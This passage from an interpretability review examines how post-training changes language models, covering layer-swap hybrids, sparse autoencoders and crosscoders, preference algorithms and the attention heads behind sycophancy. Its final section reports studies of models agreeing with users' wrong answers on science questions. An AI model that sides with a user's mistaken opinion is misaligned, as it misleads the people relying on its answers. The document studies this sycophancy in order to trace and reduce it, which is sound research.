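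The five instruction-tuned models range from 4 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Zhou tested them on 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting and safety. C was positive in every pair, from 1.25 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B. Measuring only Δ(own) would show large late effects in both rows of the table, but moving the late layers into the base model keeps the whole effect for OpenMath2 and about a third of it for the instruction-tuned models.

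The dependence has no direction, although Zhou calls C an "upstream-dependence interaction". Written out in full,

C = Y(post-trained, post-trained) − Y(post-trained, base) − Y(base, post-trained) + Y(base, base)

where the first entry is the early part and the second the late part. The formula gives the same result if the experimenter exchanges the early layers first and compares the effect under the two sets of late layers. A positive C therefore means equally that the early changes need the late ones.

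### Seven models from the same base

The two rows in the table use different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable. Zhou also used the same split to test seven post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on one set of 1,400 prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.14.

| Model | C |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | +1.39 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +1.57 |
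| Hermes 3 | +1.65 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tülu 3, final | +2.20 |

On these general prompts, OpenMath2's late layers worked slightly better when given the base state than when given their own model's. The distilled DeepSeek model also learned to solve mathematics problems, but its C is close to that of the general assistants, so the subject of the training doesn't determine C.

Continued training doesn't always raise C either. Zhou trained two LoRA adapters for the same base model on ordinary text, one on code and one on biomedical text. Prediction loss on their subjects improved by 4.7% and 4.8%, but C on the general prompts was −0.002 and +0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's C was +0.28. These were small training runs, so a low C might partly reflect small changes overall.

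C rises at each stage of Tülu 3, with the largest increase between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Preference training may not be the cause of that larger increase, because each stage starts from the previous one and uses different data, and this is only one series of models. C is also measured where each checkpoint's prediction first differs from the base model's. That position and the pair of tokens involved vary between checkpoints, so the three values come from partly different predictions.

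A stronger signal is another possible explanation, because doubling every logit difference would double C. It would not change the ratio of Δ(base) to Δ(own), so comparing that ratio across the three checkpoints would show whether the dependence itself had grown.

### The same answers, requested in two ways

Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B base models to give short answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed spelling. One version of each model learned from ordinary instructions and the other from invented codes such as "::DAX::", each of which always stood for the same format. Zhou kept the problems, correct responses, number of updates and other training settings the same, so the two versions differed only in how the format was requested. Zhou repeated the training with three random seeds, and every model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

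| Base model | Seed | C, ordinary instructions | C, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes raised C by 5.56 logits on average in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already leads the base model's early layers to represent the right format, so the late layers can use that state. But the early layers have to learn what a new code means, and late layers that receive the base model's state lack this information.

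This is good evidence that two models can learn the same responses with different dependence between early and late layers. The size of the effect is less certain. Y compares the correct token with an alternative token, and Zhou changed how the alternative is chosen after finding that it was almost never the same for the two versions. With the correct token's logit alone, the difference is still 4.13 in Llama but only 2.15 in Qwen (confidence interval 0.06 to 5.05).

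The experiment also doesn't explain why C is positive in released assistants. Their developers mostly train them on ordinary instructions, which gave Llama a strongly negative C in this experiment. Even with the codes, C stayed negative in two of the three Llama runs, which means the late changes still worked better after the base model's state. One untested explanation is that general instruction tuning may resemble learning a code in some respects. For instance, the model has to learn that a bare question calls for an answer, whereas in web text another question might follow.

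### Can we trust the hybrid models?

A model with mismatched layers might behave oddly just because its two halves were not trained together, and this disruption could produce a positive C. Suppose the base model prefers its own token by 1 logit (Y = −1) and the post-trained model prefers its own by 3 (Y = 3). If disruption left both hybrids with no preference, their Y would be 0. The late layers' effect would then be 1 after the base state and 3 after their own, so C would be 2 even though the layers had not learned to work together.

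Some of Zhou's results look like this. In the five instruction-tuned pairs, putting the post-trained late layers after the base state changed the top-ranked token in 49% of cases, but it made the post-trained model's choice the top token in only 22%. In about a quarter of cases, some other token ranked first. These results don't settle the question, because late layers that lack information from the early ones could also have this effect.

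Other results are evidence against disruption as the main explanation. OpenMath2's late layers kept their full effect in a hybrid. Rotating the activations to align the two models as closely as possible left C almost unchanged in the five pairs. C was positive wherever Zhou split the network, from 1.67 at 40% of the depth to 0.34 when only the last block was exchanged. Reporting Y separately for all four combinations would show whether the hybrids' preferences collapse toward zero.

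C is also larger than it would be on average because it was measured at the first token where the two models clearly disagree. At random later disagreements, it was only 56% as large. C also doesn't cover positions where the models agree, which may be most of them. Still, the tokens at these first disagreements can affect the final answer. On GSM8K, Zhou made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct use either its own token or the base model's at their first substantial disagreement, then let it continue normally. Accuracy was 74.9% with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. Zhou did not have the hybrids write whole answers.

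C measures dependence between two groups of layers, so it can't show whether more heads or neurons take part after post-training. One early head and one late neuron whose effects depend on each other could give a C of 2, while thousands of neurons with independent effects would give 0. A positive C is evidence that what post-training adds is spread across both groups, and that editing the late layers alone would leave part of it in place.

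### Early and middle layers can carry the change

*Represented but misread* reports similar hybrids with many different split points. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple probes could read the answer from the activations of every model tested, but the models' own answers were often no better than chance, and SFT made them worse on summaries of textbook chapters. But on a second task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", SFT greatly improved the answers of two base models that had done badly.

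The table shows results for Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers. The scores measure how well the answers separate the two classes. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means the model tends to sort the classes the wrong way round. The maximum for negated statements was about 4.15.

| Task and split | Base | SFT | Base layers below, SFT above | SFT layers below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
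| Authorship, after layer 8 | +0.43 | −0.04 | +0.59 | −0.50 |
| Negated statements, after layer 8 | −0.87 | +4.15 | +4.15 | +1.21 |
| Negated statements, after layer 12 | −0.87 | +4.15 | +1.33 | +4.15 |

For authorship, eight early layers from the base model were enough to restore the base model's performance, even though the other 24 layers had been through SFT. For negated statements, the same eight layers made no difference, and the improvement came mostly from layers 9 to 16. Results were similar in OLMo 2 7B, where the first six SFT layers reproduced the whole decline on authorship and the improvement on negated statements depended on layers 9 to 16. On short chat messages, however, both models needed 16 early SFT layers, rather than eight, to reproduce the effect of SFT.

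Disruption is a real concern in these hybrids. Apertus with its bottom eight layers taken from the SFT model scored worse on authorship than either original model. It put only 39% of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% after SFT. The hybrids stayed close to the range of the original models when judging statements about various facts, a task on which SFT had hardly changed performance. But both original models were well above chance on that task, so small disturbances would have been less visible.

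All the layers that mattered here come before the point where Zhou split the 32-layer models, so the two studies agree that late layers in an assistant can depend on changes in much earlier layers. The shift of instruction heads to earlier layers also fits an important role for early and middle layers. So does the middle-layer effect that Chaudhury attributed to DPO, although that comparison couldn't isolate preference training.

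### The change can also depend on token position

Layers process every token of the prompt, so a change in early layers could affect how the model represents the text or how it uses that representation to answer. *Represented but misread* separates these two effects by exchanging the residual stream only at selected tokens. For authorship, from layer 14 onward, exchanging it at the text's tokens made no difference, while exchanging it at the question and answer prompt that followed transferred most or all of the change. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the statement's own tokens carried 82% of the improvement at layer 12, but by layer 16 the tokens after the statement carried most of it. In Apertus, the statement's tokens never carried more than 23%. The same kind of training can therefore improve the same judgment through different tokens in different models.

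*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) splits the computation by time instead of depth, separating the processing of the prompt from the writing of the answer. As a model processes a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values, which attention uses later. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 12 narrow tasks with LoRA. They then had the original model generate an answer using the keys and values that the fine-tuned model had stored for the prompt, and had the fine-tuned model do the same with the original model's keys and values.

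Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the stored prompt, and mostly disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the original model's stored prompt. Skills such as extracting data into JSON records mostly depended on the weights that generated the answer. Much of the transfer came from a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the chat template, which were the same in every training example. A comparison that uses plain text would miss changes at the template tokens.

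This resembles the contrast between instruction-tuned models and OpenMath2, whose mathematical skill also worked without its own earlier computation. But the distilled DeepSeek model doesn't fit a simple division between habits and skills. The division by time may depend on how the model was trained, since the fine-tuned models relied less on their own stored prompt when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or updated all the weights.

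## What do sparse autoencoders and model diffing show?

A network's design determines its heads, neurons and layers, but researchers can also split the residual stream into learned directions and check which ones change in post-training. Each direction seems to carry one concept, such as "the user is asking about the model's feelings". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of these directions for one model, and a crosscoder learns a joint dictionary for two. SAEs trained on base models describe most of the activity in the matching chat models, which are post-trained to talk with users. Crosscoders have also found some directions that seem specific to chat models. But neither tool shows how many heads or neurons produce a direction, so these results are weak evidence about whether post-training spreads computation across more components.

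### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations saved from a language model, usually from the residual stream at one layer. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a standard version:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the activation at one token. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero. The result, f, is a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry is called a latent, and its value, fᵢ, is how active latent i is. The decoder multiplies each fᵢ by that latent's direction, dᵢ, and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. At the end of "The capital of Egypt is", for example, x̂ might be 6 times an "Egypt" direction plus 4 times a "capital city" direction, with smaller contributions from other latents.

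The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second part, the L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active latent, so training favours reconstructions that use few latents. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents at each token, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token over a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

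SAE dictionaries can be very large. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active at each token. The SAE was made for the GPT-4o base model and was also used on its post-trained versions.

### Do base-model dictionaries fit chat models?

If post-training replaced most of a model's directions, an SAE trained on the base model would reconstruct the chat model's activations badly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this on three pairs of models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They trained one SAE on a middle layer of each base model and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss on general text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

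| Chat model | Loss, no SAE | Loss, chat SAE | Loss, base SAE | Variance explained, chat SAE | Variance explained, base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76% | 59% |
| Gemma 1 2B Instruct | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79% | below zero |

In Mistral, the base SAE is almost as good as the chat SAE by loss, though it explains less of the variance. In Qwen, it is better than the chat SAE by loss but explains much less of the variance. It fails completely in Gemma 1, where the base and chat weights differ more than usual.

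These figures leave out the tokens with the largest activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. These tokens make up less than 1% of the total, but including them lowered the base SAE's explained variance in Mistral to 32%. Training that SAE on another 5 million tokens raised the figure to 65%. The chat SAE, trained on 800 million tokens, reached 69%.

Base SAEs transfer well to the chat model in Gemma 2, unlike in Gemma 1. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on responses written by Gemma 2 9B's chat version and found that base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that inserting a base SAE's reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's.

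Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the text in *Feature Drift*. They trained base SAEs at three depths in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same chat text added another 2 to 3%. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from the text, but changing the model and the text together would have made it look like an effect of post-training. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, even though the chat SAEs had a quarter as much training data.

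SAEs trained on a base model transfer less reliably to its instruction-tuned version near the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that SAEs trained on the base version of Dream, the diffusion model derived from Qwen2.5 7B, worked nearly as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. In Qwen3 1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a base SAE for the last layer explained only 50% of the variance in the instruct model. Testing the same SAE on the base model with the same prompts would show how much of the unexplained variance comes from post-training.

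Reinforcement learning also seems to leave the most common latents in place. *SAEPO* (2026) used a frozen SAE throughout training on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 latents active most often before training, 94 to 97% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. But these latents probably represent general features of text, which we wouldn't expect this training to change much.

### What good transfer leaves open

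An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average but still make errors in the few directions that matter for a behaviour. For example, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for Gemma with copies trained further on chat data. Both gave similar losses, but the base SAEs reconstructed the model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the further-trained copies. Lieberum and colleagues found that base SAEs looked worse by explained variance than by loss. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes the strength of existing features, but also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction.

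An SAE's error can also be larger than the change being studied. Suppose post-training changes activations by an amount equal to 10% of their variance, and the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. The whole change could then be in the unexplained part. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found this problem when comparing one model under different learned prompts. In early layers, the reconstruction error exceeded the difference between the two states, so the SAE analysis had to use late layers only.

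Good reconstruction also does not prove that a chat model has no new directions, because a dictionary with 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can approximate many new vectors by combining unrelated old directions.

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents become active, which they call feature drift. To test this, they gave base and chat models the same text and selected the tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation was closer to that activation than the base model's own activation was. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 is already 20% of their squared length.

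They also compared which latents were active. Each model activates 100 latents per token, and at these tokens the two models had about 18 to 67 in common (an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5). Some of the difference could come from instability in the SAE, since a small change in the activation can swap latents close to the cutoff. Measuring the overlap between two neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, at tokens with equally low similarity, would show how much of the difference is specific to post-training.

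### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined how far its results can be trusted. The encoder combines the two models' activations on the same text, h_base and h_chat, into one shared list of latent activations:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ_base · h_base + eⱼ_chat · h_chat + bⱼ)

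Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + c_chat

where c_base and c_chat are biases. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore sort latents by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ_chat‖ − ‖dⱼ_base‖) / max(‖dⱼ_chat‖, ‖dⱼ_base‖)]

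Δ is 0.5 if a latent's base and chat directions are equally long, 1 if the base direction is zero, and 0 if the chat direction is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A latent whose chat direction is twice as long as its base direction has a Δ of 0.75, so it falls in none of these groups.

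Researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web and chat text, with about 100 latents active at a time. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only, but most of them were also present in the base model, so they were not concepts that post-training had added.

### How the L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

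The penalty charges for the length of both directions, which can cause two kinds of error. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds 4 units to the chat model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's. With squared error and a charge of 2 per unit of length, the best length for the chat direction is 3. For a base direction of length b, the cost is

(1 − b)² + 2b = 1 + b²

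which is lowest when b is 0. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.875. With it, Δ is 1, and a concept that was only weaker in the base model appears to be absent from it.

The second error, latent decoupling, involves concepts that the crosscoder does reconstruct in both models. The crosscoder can represent such a concept with a single shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together. The L1 penalty is the same either way, because it sums the lengths of the directions regardless of how many latents they belong to. A shared concept can therefore be split into two latents that each seem specific to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents pointing in exactly the same direction.

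To detect these errors, they developed latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimizes Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio β_base / β_chat. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is (1/3) / (4/3) = 0.25, which matches the true ratio of the concept's strengths in the two models. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that is equally strong in both.

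Minder and colleagues then apply the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstructions and to its errors. A high ratio in the errors means the crosscoder left the concept out of its reconstruction of the base model's activations, as in complete shrinkage. A high ratio in the reconstructions means other latents represent the concept in the base model, as in latent decoupling. They count a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents fail at least one test.

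BatchTopK removes much of the incentive for both errors. It has no penalty that would shrink a short base direction to zero, and it limits the number of active latents, so splitting a shared concept uses two of them instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder initially appeared to find far fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed both tests. Among its 3,176 latents with the highest Δ, Minder and colleagues found more chat-specific latents than in the L1 set at every threshold they tried. They found similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

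The shared latents also tended to have longer directions in the chat model, whose activations were larger overall. Here too, post-training strengthened an existing signal, and a loose cutoff for Δ would misclassify the stronger signal as a new concept.

### What the chat-specific latents represent and do

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents clearly relate to conversation. Some respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, or requests to summarize or rewrite a text. Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. One activates on questions about personal experience, and reaches an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the chat template's markers.

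To test whether the latents affect the output, Minder and colleagues added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the rest of the chat model from there. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact chat model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The differences were more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the whole response, so they also report results for nine early tokens separately.

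| What the researchers inserted | Reduction in KL divergence, nine early tokens |
|---|---|
| All latents, L1 or BatchTopK | 78% |
| Top half of 3,176 BatchTopK latents, by Δ | 50% |
| Bottom half of the same latents | 6% |

The top half recovered nearly two-thirds as much as the full dictionary. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest, but ranking by latent scaling identified the useful ones.

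Over full responses, the dictionary recovers 59%. Inserting the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct recovers slightly more. The latents therefore capture much of how a response begins, but the dictionary leaves out at least as much information about the rest as it contains.

These percentages cover only part of the difference between the base and chat models. The later layers always come from the chat model, so the test measures only how well the latents capture changes in the first half of the network. Zhou's experiments suggest that much of what the later layers learn depends on those changes.

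Using the chat model's real activations at template markers and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, inserting the top half of the latents. Part of the effect is therefore concentrated at a few token positions, but many heads could still be writing to them.

### What a crosscoder can miss

The BatchTopK crosscoder is biased toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, displaces a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the other. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own limit on active latents, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not increase.

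Narrow changes are easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known, narrow behaviour. A BatchTopK crosscoder found a latent for the behaviour in five of the models with a budget of 200 active latents, and in four with a budget of 400. A new version of the crosscoder, which reserves latents for differences between the models, found one in all ten.

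*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures. The crosscoders are trained on middle-layer activations from two models at matching tokens, with half the data from web text and half from chats. One version has latents dedicated to each model. The researchers then add a latent's direction to a model's activations to check whether the model's behaviour changes as the latent's label predicts. A crosscoder can also take activations from different layers, so it could compare an early layer of a chat model with a later layer of its base model. That would be useful for instructed tasks, because the heads that matter for them move to earlier layers after post-training.

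Minder and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, which is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different text. If a direction exists in both models but is active on certain questions only in the chat model, the crosscoder may represent that activity with a chat-only latent. Some chat-only latents may therefore be examples of the drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

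### Do six preference algorithms change features differently?

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six algorithms on Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B. They tested PPO, DPO, GRPO, SimPO (which doesn't need a frozen reference model), ORPO (which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning) and KTO (which learns from single responses labelled good or bad). They started from released instruct models and used LoRA on the attention matrices only, so the study shows how further preference training affects models that have already been post-trained when the MLP weights don't change.

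They first trained probes to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. With KTO, the best probe's accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.92 in SmolLM3, from 0.84 to 0.96 in Llama and from 0.89 to 0.97 in Qwen. GRPO also raised it in all three. PPO and SimPO hardly changed it, while DPO and ORPO lowered it by about 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen. But the researchers appear to have probed each model on the version of the dataset that matched its algorithm, so the data could explain some of the differences. The large internal change with KTO is also surprising, because KTO used the same very low learning rate as DPO and SimPO and barely changed the models' scores on a conversation benchmark.

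Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders and found that most features remained shared between the starting and trained models. They report that DPO rotated shared features and ORPO weakened them, while KTO kept them and added useful new ones. The evidence for new features is weak. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a latent counted as specific to the trained model if its direction there was any longer than in the starting model. Minder and colleagues require it to be at least five times as long. Also, 94 to 97% of the crosscoders' latents were never active, so the comparisons depend on the remaining 3 to 6%.

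Sinha and colleagues don't measure feature redundancy, where several features can do the same job. They mention it only as something that might change in larger models. The closest result is their claim that KTO and ORPO concentrate preferences in fewer, stronger directions while other algorithms make more diffuse changes. They base this on the total activation of the latents in separate SAEs, but trained each SAE at the layer where that model's probe worked best.

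| | Llama 3.2 3B, layer | Llama 3.2 3B, total activation | Qwen3 4B, layer | Qwen3 4B, total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11 | 40 | 24 | 573 |
| SimPO | 11 | 39 | 21 | 311 |
| DPO | 13 | 48 | 22 | 362 |
| GRPO | 13 | 48 | 20 | 301 |
| KTO | 24 | 159 | 24 | 600 |
| ORPO | 25 | 170 | 22 | 397 |

The totals vary mostly with the layer. At layer 24 in Qwen, KTO's total is only 5% higher than the starting model's, and at layer 22, ORPO's is 10% higher than DPO's. Every SAE also had the same budget of 64 active latents, so the test couldn't detect a change in the number of active latents.

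Sinha and colleagues say they ran no causal ablations or activation patching and their results don't identify which components are necessary or sufficient. The study is a useful warning against treating all preference training as one process, but it doesn't show that any of the six algorithms spreads or concentrates computation.

### Why latents and components can give different answers

A latent's activation depends on the sum of what earlier components have written along its direction. The activation is the same whether one head adds 5 units or fifty heads add 0.1 each. If post-training replaced the first arrangement with the second, the computation would have spread across fifty heads, but neither an SAE nor a crosscoder would show any change. The many small neuron shifts in the DPO detoxification experiments suggest that this is a real possibility.

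Conversely, post-training could add ten chat-only latents by changing what a single head writes, because a head in OLMo 2 7B writes into 128 dimensions of the residual stream and can contribute to many latents at once. Shi and colleagues found that supervised training added more model-specific directions than reinforcement learning did. This is evidence that supervised training changed the representations more, but not that it involved more heads.

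The effective number of latents also depends on the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 to 524,000 latents on the same layer. Researchers often find that one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several specialized latents in a larger one. An effective number of latents therefore means little by itself, and comparing it between two models requires the same dictionary, or at least dictionaries of the same size and quality.

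### What would a feature-level test of spreading look like?

The test would need to measure how many latents a task uses and how many components write each one. To count the latents, researchers could train a BatchTopK crosscoder on both models, then patch each latent as they would patch a head, using the same prompts in plain text and chat format. This would give an effective number of latents for each prompt in each model.

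Two studies include parts of such a test. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* selected the 128 latents that differed most between two versions of a prompt and transferred only those. This closed 69% of the gap in the model's predictions in one comparison and 54% in another. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. It trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct further on mathematics and found the largest changes in a small share of the model's latents. Zeroing those latents quickly reduced the model's mathematics score, while zeroing random latents did not.

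Random latents are too easy a comparison. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 100 active per token, a random set of 100 would include an active latent at only about 15% of tokens. A better control would zero latents that are as active on mathematics as the changed ones but did not change in training. The result also shows that the model needs the changed latents, but it does not show whether the model needs what training changed about them. Resetting them to their values from before training would test that.

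The second measurement uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the encoder sets negative values to zero, the value of latent i is

eᵢ · (token vector) + Σ_c eᵢ · o_c + bᵢ

where eᵢ is the latent's encoder vector, o_c is the output of component c, and the sum covers all components before that layer. Each term is one component's direct contribution. Suppose a latent gets 4 units from one head and 0.5 from each of two others in the base model, and 0.5 from each of ten heads after post-training. Its total is 5 in both models, but the effective number of heads, as a participation ratio, rises from 1.5 to 10. Researchers would still need to ablate the heads, separately and together, because these contributions leave out indirect effects and backups.

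Researchers should treat the reconstruction error as a separate term in both models, since it accounts for much of the chat model's behaviour over full responses. They should also repeat the analysis with dictionaries trained from different random seeds to see how much the effective number of latents varies by chance.

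## Are refusal and sycophancy carried by a few components?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few attention heads account for most of the effect of a user's stated opinion. Instruction tuning mainly strengthens heads that already did this in the base model. Refusal depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream, but it's unclear how many components write to that direction, and the number seems to vary with the model and the training.

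### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-choice science questions from MMLU, with and without an added remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. It analyzed only the questions that a model answered correctly without the remark and wrongly with it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with at least one wrong opinion on 33% of the questions it answered correctly without a remark.

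A third version of each question leaves out the opinion and swaps the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. If the right answer moves from D to B, the model's choice also moves from D to B, this time correctly. Heads that matter both for this change and for the change caused by the opinion probably retrieve answers in general, while heads that matter only when there is an opinion probably handle the opinion.

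To find these heads, Chen and colleagues patched activations at the last token from the plain question into each altered version. If D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the effect of a patch is

effect = (D after patching − D in the altered run) / (D in the plain run − D in the altered run)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

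In Llama, patching the whole residual stream had almost no effect on the swapped-letter questions before layer 17 of 32, and a large effect from there on. When the prompt included an opinion, the effect began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. From layer 17 on, the heads that matter, which Chen and colleagues call answer retrieval heads, are largely the same in both conditions (a correlation of 0.85). In earlier layers the correlation is only 0.26, and the strongest heads, called opinion heads, matter only when the user has stated an opinion.

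The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice instead of the answer itself. Moving an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving an answer retrieval head's output did. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were also among the ten strongest when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it.

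But only four of the ten heads were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Several of the heads that mattered specifically in this case encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Monitoring the opinion heads would therefore miss part of what people call sycophancy.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looks for sycophancy by training probes on the outputs of attention heads in Gemma 3. It compares the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest. The high-accuracy heads attend mostly to the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees, and steering them reduces sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues object that probes alone can't distinguish a head that carries the opinion from one that carries the final answer, since the outputs of both predict what the model will say.

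### Few heads in Llama, more in Mistral and Gemma

Chen and colleagues also patched the opinion heads together, starting with the strongest. Before patching, every answer in these samples was sycophantic.

| Instruct model | Opinion heads patched | Sycophantic answers left | Largest gain in accuracy from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10 | 18.6% | 16 points |
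| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 23.0% | 18 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 13.1% | 18 points |

Llama has 544 heads in the layers before answer retrieval, so four heads are less than 1% of the candidates. At least in Llama, this behaviour is about as concentrated as any in the studies covered so far. In all three models, ablating any one opinion head lowered accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6 points.

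The signal is spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma, but this doesn't show that post-training spread it. Chen and colleagues tested only the instruct versions of these two models, and the base versions may already have used as many heads. The three families also differ in architecture and pretraining data, as well as in post-training.

### Did tuning strengthen the opinion heads or add more?

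Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching in Llama's base model. Layers and heads have the same numbering in both versions, so they can be compared directly.

| | Early heads, with an opinion | Late heads, with swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads in common | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and instruct effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
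| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

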